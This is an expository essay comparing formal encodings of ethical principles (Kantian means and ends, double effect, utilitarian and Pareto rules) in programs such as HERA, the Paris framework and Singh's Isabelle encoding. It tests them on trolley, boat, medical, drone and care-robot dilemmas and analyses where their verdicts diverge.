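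### Suicide, amputation, flowers and a false promise

Lindner and Bentzen test their definitions mainly on Kant's own examples. In one, Bob is in severe pain and considers suicide. The action is suicide, Bob's death is both its consequence and its goal, and the only entry in the affect relation is that the suicide affects Bob. Bob is a means under both readings, because the act affects him and brings about the goal, but no goal affects him positively, because he no longer exists once the goal comes about. The rule therefore forbids the suicide, as Kant did.

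In a modified version of the example, an amputation saves Bob's life. The amputation affects Bob negatively, but its goal, his survival, affects him positively. Bob is both a means and an end, so the rule permits the amputation. The principle of double effect, taken strictly, would forbid the amputation because the principle never allows a bad means.

The verdict on suicide depends on what the modeller puts in the affect relation. Bob wants to die to be relieved of pain, so a modeller could reasonably record that death affects him positively. With that entry, Bob would be an end and the rule would permit the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen leave the entry out because they hold that a person who no longer exists can't benefit. That is a respectable view in philosophy, but the program doesn't derive it. The problem comes partly from Kant's own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's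 *Treating Persons as Means* notes that it's hard to see how, on Kant's account, people who violate their duties to themselves treat themselves merely as means.

The rule can also forbid an action that harms nobody, which Lindner and Bentzen say no other principle formalised at the time could do. When Bob gives Alice flowers only to please Celia, Alice's happiness is a means to his goal but not part of it, so the rule forbids the gift. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the same gift becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the rule is demanding. Taxi passengers must count the driver's earnings among their goals, and people who defend themselves against a would-be murderer must also aim for the attacker to stay out of jail.

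In the simpler case of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending never to repay it. Alice is a means under both readings, and Bob's goal of keeping the money affects her negatively, so the rule forbids borrowing it.

### Wide duties and the case HERA can't handle

Kant also recognised wide duties, such as helping others, which leave people some freedom in how and when to fulfil them. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Alice is drowning and Bob could rescue her but does not. The rule permits this because Bob does not use Alice for anything.

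To deal with such cases, they add a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, among the actions that the rule permits, one whose goals positively affect the most patients. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits her and refraining has no goal, so Bob must rescue her. This addition makes the Kantian test relative, because Bob's duty now depends on his alternatives.

The principle counts the people whom the agent aims to benefit and ignores those the action harms. The result is worse in the reversed trolley case. If refraining has no goal, as in the drowning example, the meritorious principle under Reading 1 would require the agent to pull the lever and kill five people to save one.

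Lindner and Bentzen's model cannot account for one of Kant's examples, in which Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant holds that Bob has a duty to develop his talent. In the model, laziness disadvantages nobody, and the goals of enjoying life and making art both benefit Bob, so neither the basic rule nor the meritorious principle distinguishes between the two options. The modeller could add an audience that would enjoy Bob's art, but Lindner and Bentzen reject this because Kant describes the duty as one Bob owes himself. They leave the example for further research.

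### The Paris version of the same rule

The Paris module and HERA's encode the same sentence from Kant as different tests. Like Reading 2, the Paris module covers everyone the action affects, but it checks only whether each effect was an aim. It doesn't distinguish between good and bad effects or check whether anyone benefits from the aim.

The module is therefore too strict in some cases. In the medical example, the programmer also counts leaving patients' condition unchanged as an event that involves them. Because the treatment aims to cure, the module would forbid even a harmless drug if it failed to help one patient.

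In other cases the module is far too lenient. Suppose an assassin shoots someone in order to kill them, and nobody else is involved. The only event that involves a person is then an aim of the action, so the module permits the murder. HERA forbids it under both readings, because the goal affects the victim negatively. No reading of Kant permits this killing. The error comes from treating "the effect on this person was the aim" as if it meant "this person was an end". For Kant, treating someone as an end means respecting their worth, which the assassin does not do.

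### Encoding the universal law

Kant's first formulation, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on principles (maxims) that they could at the same time will as universal laws. According to Dyoub and colleagues, Tom Powers examined whether logics of obligation, or logics that allow exceptions, could implement this formulation. Lindner and Bentzen note that Powers's 2006 article gave no detailed formalisation, and in 2018 they still called the problem open.

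Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, set out to automate Kant's theory in a way that is faithful to the philosophical literature. Singh chose Kant's theory because it seemed the most natural to automate, not because it seemed the best. The program judges maxims of the form "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An example is "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan to get easy money".

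Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone adopts a bad maxim. On the logical interpretation, the act becomes impossible. For example, nobody could make promises if everyone broke them. This interpretation doesn't explain why killing is wrong, because killing would still be possible if everyone did it. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's practical interpretation, on which a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own goal once everyone acted on it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* gives the example of murdering a rival for a job. On this view the murder is wrong because, if everyone did the same, the murderer couldn't keep the job securely, since someone else who wanted it would murder them.

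Singh's definitions refer to possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be:

- An agent wills a maxim if, at every world where C holds, the agent does A.
- A maxim is effective for an agent if, at every world, G holds if and only if the agent wills the maxim.
- A maxim is not universalizable if, whenever everyone wills it, it is not effective.
- If a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is prohibited.

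The encoding adds about 100 lines to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that helps people write and check proofs. Singh uses it to defend two of Korsgaard's arguments. One is that lying is wrong but joking is not. A lie, unlike a joke, works only if someone believes it, and Singh assumes that nobody would believe a statement that everyone made falsely.

The other argument concerns the murderer at the door, which Ganascia programmed in 2007. Korsgaard points out that the murderer conceals the plan to kill, so the person who answers the door is lying to a liar. Singh's program permits this lie, whereas Ganascia's Kantian program required the truth. Both programs encode the universal law, but they apply it to different descriptions of the act.

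The printed definitions have a serious problem, because they make the axiom prohibit every well-formed maxim, whatever it is about. Singh calls a maxim well-formed if its circumstances (C) don't already contain the act (A) or the goal (G), and added this condition after discovering that the axiom was otherwise inconsistent. The formula for it requires "if C then G" and "if C then A" to be false at every world. In standard logic, "if C then G" is false only where C is true and G is false, so a well-formed maxim is one whose circumstances hold at every world, while its goal never comes about and the agent never does the act. Such an agent doesn't will the maxim, so it is false that everyone wills it. A maxim is defined as "not universalizable" if a certain result follows when everyone wills it. Since that never happens, every well-formed maxim meets the definition automatically, and the axiom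 prohibits it.

The published proofs fit this diagnosis. The proof that lying is prohibited cites neither the definition of lying nor the assumption about trust. The common-sense assumptions in the proof about the murderer also go unused, according to a comment there. The proofs that joking and lying to the murderer are permissible also start from well-formed maxims, which suggests that they succeed only because their assumptions contradict each other. Singh presumably meant to require some world where the circumstances hold without the act or the goal. The printed proofs don't support the intended arguments, though a corrected definition might well do so.

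*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* uses the same practical interpretation but tests for a contradiction directly. The agent wills the maxim and, at the same time, a world in which everyone acts on it, and the logic derives what follows. In the paper's example, Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The proof needs three background facts:

- Someone else also wants money for travel.
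- A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes Karli's promise, so it brings in no money. But in acting on the maxim, Karli takes the promise to be a way of getting money. Karli therefore wills both that the promise works and that it doesn't.

The same method yields a duty to help. Suppose that, to have more free time, Karli never helps anyone. If everyone did this, nobody would help Karli. But people must be alive to will anything, and nobody stays alive without some help, for instance as a baby. HERA needed an additional principle to require the rescue of Alice, but here the duty to help follows from the same axiom as the ban on false promises.

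The proof about promising still assumes, unrealistically, that a single false promise anywhere would stop everyone from believing promises. The paper acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that its logic cannot represent this, because it can express "all" and "some" but not "most".

Such background facts are claims about how people behave, so a programmer could check them against evidence. Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, proposes a similar check for a related principle of generalization. The proposal uses logic to state what must be true for a rule of action to be ethical, then machine learning to estimate whether it is true. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, in *Taking Principles Seriously*, also favour separating these two steps, because this avoids deriving what people ought to do from facts alone.

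However, evidence can't settle how to describe the act. Singh gives the example of a maxim of lying for easy money when the liar is called John Doe. It passes the test because so few people have that name that their lies would not destroy trust. To exclude it, someone has to decide that a person's name is morally irrelevant. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* gives the example of a murderer who describes the killing as destroying a collection of cells, a description that is true but might make the killing permissible. Singh leaves the choice of morally relevant circumstances to future work, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* acknowledges that describing an act properly may still require moral judgement.

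### What counts as a faithful encoding

Modules with the same name differ for double effect as well as for Kant. HERA's double-effect principle has separate conditions about what the agent intends, while the Paris module infers intention from the causal chain. In the medical example, the treatment Beta cures 30 patients and kills 25. A doctor who gave Beta because they wanted the 25 patients to die would fail HERA's second condition. The Paris module would permit it, because the deaths lead to nothing good and the total is +5. HERA also requires a total above zero, whereas the Paris module forbids only a total below zero, so only the Paris module can permit an action that breaks even.

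Agreement with the philosopher's text is one possible standard of faithfulness, but Lindner and Bentzen explicitly don't aim for a correct interpretation of Kant. They offer a "rational reconstruction" of what they take to be his central ideas, precise enough to give verdicts. This seems reasonable, since scholars disagree about the correct interpretation. Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, defends two accounts against the philosopher Samuel Kerstein. Roughly, what matters on the "end-sharing" account is whether the other person could share the agent's end, and on the "possible consent" account, whether they could agree to the treatment. HERA and the Paris framework have no variable for consent. This matters for the taxi driver, who agrees to the trip and gets paid. That would normally be enough on a consent account, but HERA also requires the passenger to have the driver's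 earnings as a goal.

Singh proposes a more systematic standard of eight tests, based on the literature and on moral intuition. For example, obligations must never contradict each other, an obligation for one person must hold for everyone, and the formalisation must be able to prohibit both acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The basic logic without Kant's rule passes none, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and Singh's passes all eight.

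Publishing such tests is a good idea, because other researchers can then argue about what the encoding is supposed to do. But Singh used them while developing the encoding, so a perfect score is weak evidence. The tests also mainly cover prohibitions, and none of the eight tests whether the encoding permits an innocent act. An encoding that prohibited every well-formed maxim would pass the killing and promising tests, but for the wrong reason.

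*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more sceptical of the whole project. It argues that formal approaches often fail to capture ethical behaviour adequately, and that the deeper problem is that ethics itself has no unified theory of what people ought to do. The lack of a unified theory explains some of the disagreements above. HERA needs two readings of "means" because Kant's sentence supports both, and better programming wouldn't show which is right. But it doesn't explain why the Paris module permits murder or why Singh defines a well-formed maxim as he does. Those are encoding mistakes that philosophers of any school could agree need fixing.

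A workable standard would require the module to give the right verdict wherever the theory's supporters agree, including on simple variations that its programmers didn't have in mind, such as the assassin or the reversed trolley. It would also require the module to reach that verdict for the theory's own reasons, from facts that someone could enter without already knowing the answer. HERA's treatment of the false promise meets both requirements, because anyone can see that losing 100 dollars affects Alice negatively. Its treatment of suicide meets only the first, because it depends on whether death can benefit Bob, which a defender and a critic of Kant's view would dispute.

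HERA at least makes one of these choices visible by defining "means" separately for each reading, so a user can check whether Bob is a means under either. But the ready-made Kantian principle in Lindner and Bentzen's demonstration uses Reading 1. A programmer who loads it as "Kant" without reading the definitions gets a module that permits pulling the lever.

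## Running the tests and comparing the verdicts

### HERA on the trolley, the boat and the lie

Lindner and colleagues ran three of HERA's principles on the trolley, the overloaded boat and the care robot that lies to Mr Smith:

| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the person overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
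| Double effect | permissible | not applicable | permissible | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permissible | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |

The utilitarian module always favours acting because acting has the higher total. The totals are 4 against −4 for the trolley, 2 against −4 for the boat, and 4 against −5 for the lie.

The Pareto principle gives a different verdict on refraining in two of the cases. Refraining spares the person on the sidetrack in one and spares Mr Smith a false belief in the other. Under the principle, five lives or Mr Smith's health can't outweigh these advantages, so refraining is permitted. In the boat case, refraining has no such advantage because the biggest person dies either way. The other three also die unless that person is thrown overboard, so throwing dominates refraining.

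Double effect forbids the lie, which the other two principles permit. Mr Smith's false belief is bad and makes him healthy, so the robot would be using a bad means to a good end. If the modeller assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead, double effect still forbids the lie because the act itself is then bad.

That second way of modelling the lie changes the Pareto verdict, which Lindner and colleagues don't mention. Their definition of dominance compares only consequences. If the −1 is on the act, lying has no bad consequences, so it dominates refraining, and the Pareto principle forbids the robot to refrain. The table's Pareto verdicts therefore hold only if the −1 is on the false belief.

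Double effect permits throwing someone overboard, which may seem surprising. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. But the condition about bad means depends on whether the death causes the others to survive. In this model, they survive because the boat stays afloat, not because of the death, so the throw would pass this condition even if it did cause the death.

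The paper's table marks refraining "not applicable" under double effect in all three dilemmas, but its text later describes refraining as permissible in the trolley and lying cases. This inconsistency matters most for the care robot. Under double effect, the robot must not lie if "not applicable" counts as permission, but otherwise it has no permitted action.

Lindner and colleagues chose these three principles because they give different verdicts on these three dilemmas, so the table can't show how often the principles would disagree in a robot's ordinary work.

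### The boat described differently

The following calculation is new and does not come from Lindner and colleagues, though it uses their definitions. It replaces the consequence "the biggest person dies" with two others:

- the biggest person dies by being thrown := throw
- the biggest person dies by sinking := the boat sinks

Each has a utility of −1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the model stays the same. The same people die under each option as before, and the totals are still 2 and −4, so the utilitarian verdicts don't change.

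The Pareto verdict on refraining does change. Throwing dominates refraining only if every bad fact under throwing is also a fact under refraining. "Dies by being thrown" is a fact only if the crew throw the person overboard, so throwing no longer dominates and refraining becomes permissible.

The do-no-harm principle now forbids the throw, because in the new model the throw is a but-for cause of "dies by being thrown". In the original model it caused nothing bad. Double effect still permits the throw, since neither way of dying helps to save the others and the good that the throw causes still outweighs the bad.

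Both descriptions are accurate. The split makes sense only to someone who thinks it matters whether the crew or the sea kills the person, and not just who survives. If a modeller takes splitting too far and labels every harm with the action that led to it, an option with any bad consequence can never dominate another, so the Pareto principle forbids very little.

### The medical dilemma

In Berreby and colleagues' example, a doctor must choose one of three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. The table gives the results for 100 patients. Its last two columns show the totals under two theories of the Good, one based on the value of helpfulness and the other on the right to life.

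| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | +5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | +20 | 40 |

With Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients recover only because they receive organs from the 30 patients whom the treatment kills.

Berreby and colleagues ran eight modules with each theory of the Good. An arrow in the next table marks a verdict that changed when they replaced helpfulness with the right to life.

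| Module | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely detrimental actions | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Least bad consequence | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Benefits versus costs | forbidden → permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | forbidden → permissible | forbidden | permissible → forbidden |
| Rule utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | permissible |
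| Code of conduct | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Kant's rule about persons | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect | forbidden → permissible | permissible | forbidden |

Four of the eight modules give all three treatments the same verdict, so they don't help the doctor choose. Every treatment cures somebody, so none is purely detrimental. Every treatment also kills somebody, which breaks the code of conduct. Because those deaths are not the doctor's aim, every treatment also breaks the Paris version of Kant's rule. Rule utilitarianism puts all three treatments under one rule, so it can't distinguish between them.

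When the Good is helpfulness, the other four modules give different verdicts. Least bad consequence favours Alpha because it kills the fewest people. Benefits versus costs rejects only Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. Act utilitarianism favours Gamma because it has the highest total, +20. Double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does net harm and Gamma uses some patients' deaths to cure others.

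With the right to life, a patient who stays ill counts as much as one who recovers, so cures no longer make any difference. Each treatment's total is the number of survivors minus the number of deaths, or 100 minus twice the deaths. Act utilitarianism therefore picks Alpha, the treatment that kills the fewest people. Gamma goes from best to worst, although the theory of the Right and the results for the patients have not changed.

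The verdict can also switch without any appeal to rights. Berreby and colleagues call the helpfulness totals net lives saved, but they are cures minus deaths. Weighting a cure and a death equally is questionable when unchanged patients go on living with the disease. If a death instead counts w times as much as a cure, Alpha's total is 15 − 20w and Gamma's is 50 − 30w, and the two are equal when w is 3.5. Act utilitarianism picks Gamma when w is below 3.5 and Alpha when it is above, and it never picks Beta.

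### The revised medical dilemma

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia revised the example in 2018 in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*. They kept helpfulness as a value and added a second, respect for the dead, which every transplant violates. This lowers Gamma's score by 30 points to −10, so act utilitarianism now picks Beta. Across the two papers, act utilitarianism picks each of the three treatments at least once, depending only on what counts as good.

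They also changed the theory of rights, because they no longer thought that not violating a right was enough to make an event good. An event now has to restore something the right protects or prevent something bad. They don't rerun the right to life on the medical case, but the result is easy to work out for the basic causal model they use there. No treatment restores anyone's life, so only the deaths count and the totals are −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism still picks Alpha, but benefits versus costs now forbids all three treatments, which the 2017 version permitted.

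Other verdicts changed because the case was described differently. In 2017, all the deaths from one treatment formed a single event. The 2018 program divides the patients into 20 groups of five and treats the death of each group as a separate event. The worst single event is now the same for every treatment, so the least-bad-consequence module permits all three instead of only Alpha. This is a published counterpart to the boat calculation. Berreby and colleagues point out that the verdict depends on how the deaths are grouped, and they add a second version of the module that sums all the harm and again permits only Alpha.

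Rule utilitarianism's verdicts changed because the treatments were assigned to different rules. Alpha now falls under a rule against supporting animal testing, and Beta and Gamma fall under a rule against treatments without clinical tests. With helpfulness alone, the module forbids Alpha, which scores −5, and permits Beta and Gamma, which together score +25. Adding respect for the dead lowers their total to −5, so the module forbids Beta as well, although nothing about Beta has changed.

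The 2018 version has ten modules. With helpfulness as the only value, they produce seven of the eight possible ways to permit or forbid three treatments. The missing one permits Alpha and Gamma but not Beta. In this example, a designer who wanted a particular answer could almost always find a module that gives it.

Agreement between modules can also mean less than it seems. Berreby and colleagues show that benefits versus costs and the ban on purely detrimental actions permit every action that double effect permits, so their permissions add nothing once double effect has permitted an action. Similarly, HERA's Pareto principle permits every action that its utilitarian principle permits, because an action that dominates another also has a higher total. This weakens the argument that a plan which passes several principles should be acceptable to more people, at least for principles that overlap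 in this way.

Adding more modules takes very little computing time. On an ordinary desktop processor, the medical example took 1.8 seconds when the program ran one layer at a time. It spent 1.6 seconds working out what happens under each treatment and 0.16 seconds on all the verdicts together.

### Three frameworks on the trolley, the bridge and the drone

In a separate comparison at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier formalised three ethical frameworks and applied them to the trolley dilemma and its best-known variant (*How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, 2016). In the variant, the agent is on a bridge over the track and can save the five people only by pushing a heavy man off it to stop the trolley. Their 2018 paper, *Embedded ethics*, added a dilemma about a military drone sent to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition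 factory. Before the drone reaches it, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile and be destroyed, or continue its mission and let the civilians come to harm.

| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: move the switch | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Trolley: do nothing | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
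| Bridge: push the man | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Bridge: do nothing | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Drone: block the missile | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Drone: destroy the launcher | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on the criterion |

The utilitarian framework rates a decision acceptable only if both its good effects and its bad effects are preferable to those of the alternative, which it then rates unacceptable. If neither option is better on both counts, it returns "undetermined" for both, as it did for the drone's options until Bonnemains and colleagues ranked human lives above goods.

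The verdicts in the deontological column only reflect how the modeller labelled each decision, as good, neutral or bad. The framework accepts every decision except those labelled bad. It rejects pushing the man because the modeller labelled that bad, not because the program derived the verdict from a duty. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are hard to assign. Their example is that people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945.

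Under ONERA's version of double effect, doing nothing is unacceptable in the trolley case, whereas HERA's table lists it as "not applicable". In the ONERA model, unlike HERA's, doing nothing leads to the trolley hitting five people, and five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. In the bridge case, ONERA's version rules out both options, leaving the agent with no acceptable decision.

Bonnemains and colleagues also measured how similar the frameworks are by the share of decisions on which they agree. Over three dilemmas, they found that the utilitarian and deontological frameworks were quite different and that double effect was close to both. In the four trolley and bridge decisions above, double effect agrees with the utilitarian framework three times and with the deontological one twice, while the utilitarian and deontological frameworks agree only once. These numbers don't show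 much about the theories in general, because there are so few decisions and all come from cases designed to divide people.

The drone's double-effect verdicts are the strangest in the table. The drone is not allowed to block the missile, because its own destruction would be a bad means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

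The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. The only harm here is injury to the civilians, and the benefits are an undamaged drone, a completed mission and a safe factory. One criterion requires every harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harming the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, so the decision passes. The other criterion requires every benefit to have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. The decision fails because harming civilians is out of proportion to keeping a drone undamaged. It would pass if saving the factory were its only benefit, which is perverse because an extra benefit should not make a harm harder to justify.

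The two frameworks also use different values here. The utilitarian one ranks any harm to humans as worse than any loss of goods, while double effect treats harm to the civilians as proportionate to saving a factory. If double effect accepts destroying the launcher and the utilitarian framework doesn't, part of the disagreement comes from these different values and would remain even if both applied the same theory.

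### Finding the source of a disagreement

Bonnemains and colleagues argue in *Embedded ethics* that formalising ethics makes subjectivity easier to locate but doesn't remove it. Berreby and colleagues suggest locating it by replacing one part of the framework while holding the others constant. The following procedure applies this idea to two conflicting verdicts.

1. Find the condition that decided each verdict. HERA's output includes the conditions that an action met or violated. Also check that both modules used the same values and the same description.
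2. Change the values and keep everything else. If a reasonable change removes the conflict, the disagreement is at least partly about what is good. Gamma and Alpha are an example, since the choice between them depends on whether a death counts more than 3.5 times as much as a cure.
3. Change the causal description without changing what happens to anyone. Split or merge consequences, and try giving inaction effects of its own. If the verdict changes, as it did for the boat, the dispute is about how to describe the case.
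4. Change the stated intention. If the bystander at the switch also intends the death of the person on the sidetrack, HERA's double-effect principle forbids the throw, while the utilitarian and Pareto verdicts stay the same.
5. If the conflict survives all of these changes, its source is the theory.

HERA's utilitarian principle permits the lie to Mr Smith, and double effect forbids it. If the false belief has a utility of 0, both principles permit the lie, and at −11 or lower both forbid it. They give different verdicts anywhere from −1 to −10, so the conflict doesn't depend on an exact number. Moving the −1 from the false belief to the act of lying doesn't remove the conflict, and neither does giving the robot more good intentions. A modeller could remove it by making the false belief a side effect, but that would misdescribe the case, since the lie works only because Mr Smith believes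 it. The conflict reflects a real difference between the principles over whether a good result can justify a bad means.

The theories also seem to disagree about the bridge case, but this disagreement depends more on how the case is described. The 2018 Paris program includes a version in which pushing a man off a bridge kills one person and throwing the switch kills two. Act utilitarianism picks the push and double effect picks the switch. The program treats the crash as a single event that both stops the train and kills the man, so his death counts as part of the means. A modeller could instead have the man's body stop the train and his death follow from the collision. The death would then be a side effect, and the program's double-effect module would permit the push as well. Defenders of double effect would probably reject this description, but they would need an argument about what counts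 as a means, and the program doesn't contain one.

Changing one input at a time can miss a disagreement that depends on two of them. Suppose the drone's modeller lists the safe factory as the only benefit of destroying the launcher and requires every harm to be proportionate to some benefit. Double effect permits the decision, and still permits it if the modeller either adds the undamaged drone to the list or switches to the other criterion. It rejects the decision if the modeller makes both changes. When no single change alters the verdict, pairs of changes are worth testing before attributing the disagreement to the theory.

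## Judging whole plans and handling uncertain values

Every case so far involves a single choice, but most robots have to carry out several actions in a row. A program called a planner takes the current situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. One way to make the plan ethical would be to run HERA's modules on each action separately.

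Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, explain that judging each action separately doesn't work because some plans make things worse before they make them better. Suppose a care robot has to wake a patient at night to give them medicine. A utilitarian module that evaluated only the waking would forbid it, because letting the patient sleep has a higher utility at that moment, and the patient would never get the medicine. Harm tests can instead be too permissive. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, points out that pulling the lever in the trolley case has no immediate bad effect, so a module that checked only immediate effects would miss the death that follows.

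### How the planning version works

Lindner and colleagues therefore judge the plan as a whole. They describe a situation with variables, such as the lever's position, and call a variable together with its value a fact. The agent's actions change the facts, and so do outside events, which happen at fixed times if their preconditions hold. In the trolley model, pulling the lever changes only the lever's position. At time 1, an outside event moves the trolley onto the track that the lever points to, and at time 2 the trolley kills whoever is there. The program extends a short plan with empty actions until the last outside event is over, so a plan can't pass the tests by stopping before the trolley arrives.

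Actions and facts have utilities, as in the earlier HERA models, and the utility of a final state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. Harm during a plan therefore doesn't count unless the modeller adds a fact that records it and stays true until the end. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) instead combines a priority order with temporal logic, which can express conditions on the whole course of a plan.

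To find out what a plan causes, the program deletes parts of it and runs the rest. It can replace an action with an empty action, or keep the action and remove one of its effects. If a later action then becomes impossible, the program skips it and continues, because otherwise many of the shortened plans would stop too early to show what the deleted part caused.

The program has to consider every combination of deletions, because deleting one effect at a time can miss a means to the goal. In an example from the paper, a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting either light alone makes no difference, and only deleting both shows that lighting the room was a means to the goal. Deleting every occurrence of an effect can also fail. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light as it was, while deleting one changes it.

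In a 2018 version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues compare this method with an earlier definition of "means" by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, which relies on the order of the actions. A robot announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. The earlier definition counts Bob's wish for tea as a means to Alice getting hers, just because the robot serves Bob first. The deletion test sensibly doesn't count it as a means, since Alice would still get her tea if Bob didn't want any.

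### Six principles and their verdicts

The paper defines six principles for plans. A plan is permissible under each of them if it meets the following condition:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan has a utility below zero.
- **Utilitarian:** no alternative leads to a final state with a higher utility.
- **Do no harm:** every bad fact in the final state would still be there whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
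- **Asimovian** (after Asimov's first law of robotics): no alternative would have avoided any of the bad facts in the final state.
- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal. A fact is a means if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make the goal fail.
- **Double effect:** the plan passes the deontological and no-instrumental-harm tests, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, and the final state has a utility above zero.

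Lindner and colleagues test these on the trolley case and its footbridge variant. The goal in both is for the five people to survive. Deaths and survival have the same utilities as in HERA's trolley model, and pushing the man off the bridge itself has a utility of −1.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
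| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible | forbidden |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | permissible |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| Double effect | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |

The paper doesn't state the double-effect verdict on doing nothing, but the definition implies that it is forbidden, because the final state totals 1 − 5 = −4. HERA's 2017 version returned "not applicable" here. In the footbridge case, double effect now forbids both pushing and not pushing, which few defenders of the principle would accept.

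The change comes from the last condition. The 2017 version weighed only what the action causes, whereas the planning version weighs everything in the final state, including things the agent can't influence. Suppose the trolley model also contains an earthquake elsewhere with a utility of −10. The total after pulling the lever is then −6 instead of 4, so double effect forbids pulling it, although the lever has no effect on the earthquake.

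Pushing the man fails double effect for two reasons: the push is bad in itself, and his death is a means. Both depend on the modeller's choices. The modeller assigns the −1 for pushing by hand. The death counts as a means because, much as in the 2018 Paris program, a single item ("dead on the track") both records the death and stops the trolley. If the modeller split that item in two, the death would no longer count as a means, and only the −1 would rule out the push.

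### Why the Asimovian principle permits nothing

The Asimovian principle treats each harm separately and doesn't weigh one against another. If the agent pulls the lever, one person dies who would otherwise have lived, and if it does nothing, five people die whom it could have saved. Each option involves a harm that the other avoids, so the principle forbids both. HERA's Pareto principle permits both for the same reason.

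The verdict also depends on what counts as an alternative. Under the paper's definition, a plan must reach the goal, so doing nothing isn't a plan because it doesn't save the five. If the Asimovian principle compared only plans in this sense, it would permit pulling the lever, because every plan that saves the five kills the one. Lindner and colleagues reach their verdict by counting doing nothing as a plan anyway. This seems right for a harm test, since an agent shouldn't be able to excuse a harm by choosing a goal that requires it.

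Any plan that the Asimovian principle permits also passes the do-no-harm test, because if no alternative avoids a harm, then leaving out some of the plan's own actions doesn't avoid it either.

### Why harmless plans can still use harm as a means

A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still fail the no-instrumental-harm test, even though the second test is supposed to be more lenient. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract example. It has a neutral fact p, a harmful fact h and a goal g, all false at the start. The agent's only action makes p and h true. An outside event then makes g true if p and h are both true or both false. The event also makes h true in any case.

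| What happens before the event | p | h | Goal reached? | Harm at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | true | true | yes | yes |
| The agent does nothing | false | false | yes | yes |
| The agent acts, but without the effect h | true | false | no | yes |

The harm occurs even if the agent does nothing, so the plan passes the do-no-harm test. But if the action had made only p true, the goal would have failed. The harm is therefore a means to the goal, and the plan fails the no-instrumental-harm test. The results differ because the first test removes the whole action, while the second removes only one of its effects.

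Surprisingly, the do-no-harm test also permits temporary harm if the plan later undoes it, but forbids a plan that removes an existing harm and then brings it back. Suppose a robot frees a trapped resident and then locks them in again. The resident is in the same position as before, but the plan fails the test because, without the second action, they would have ended up free.

Like HERA's but-for test, it misses harm that would have happened anyway. If a robot shoots a man whom an unstoppable trolley would kill a minute later, both the do-no-harm test and the Asimovian test permit the shooting. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), which also identifies causes by removing actions from a sequence, acknowledges the same weakness.

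### What each check costs

Lindner and colleagues also work out how hard each principle is to check for a given plan.

| Principles | What the program has to examine | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | each action in the plan, once | polynomial time |
| Do no harm, do no instrumental harm, double effect | combinations of deletions from the plan | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | everything the agent could have done instead | PSPACE-complete |

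"Polynomial time" means the computation needed grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. Here it grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

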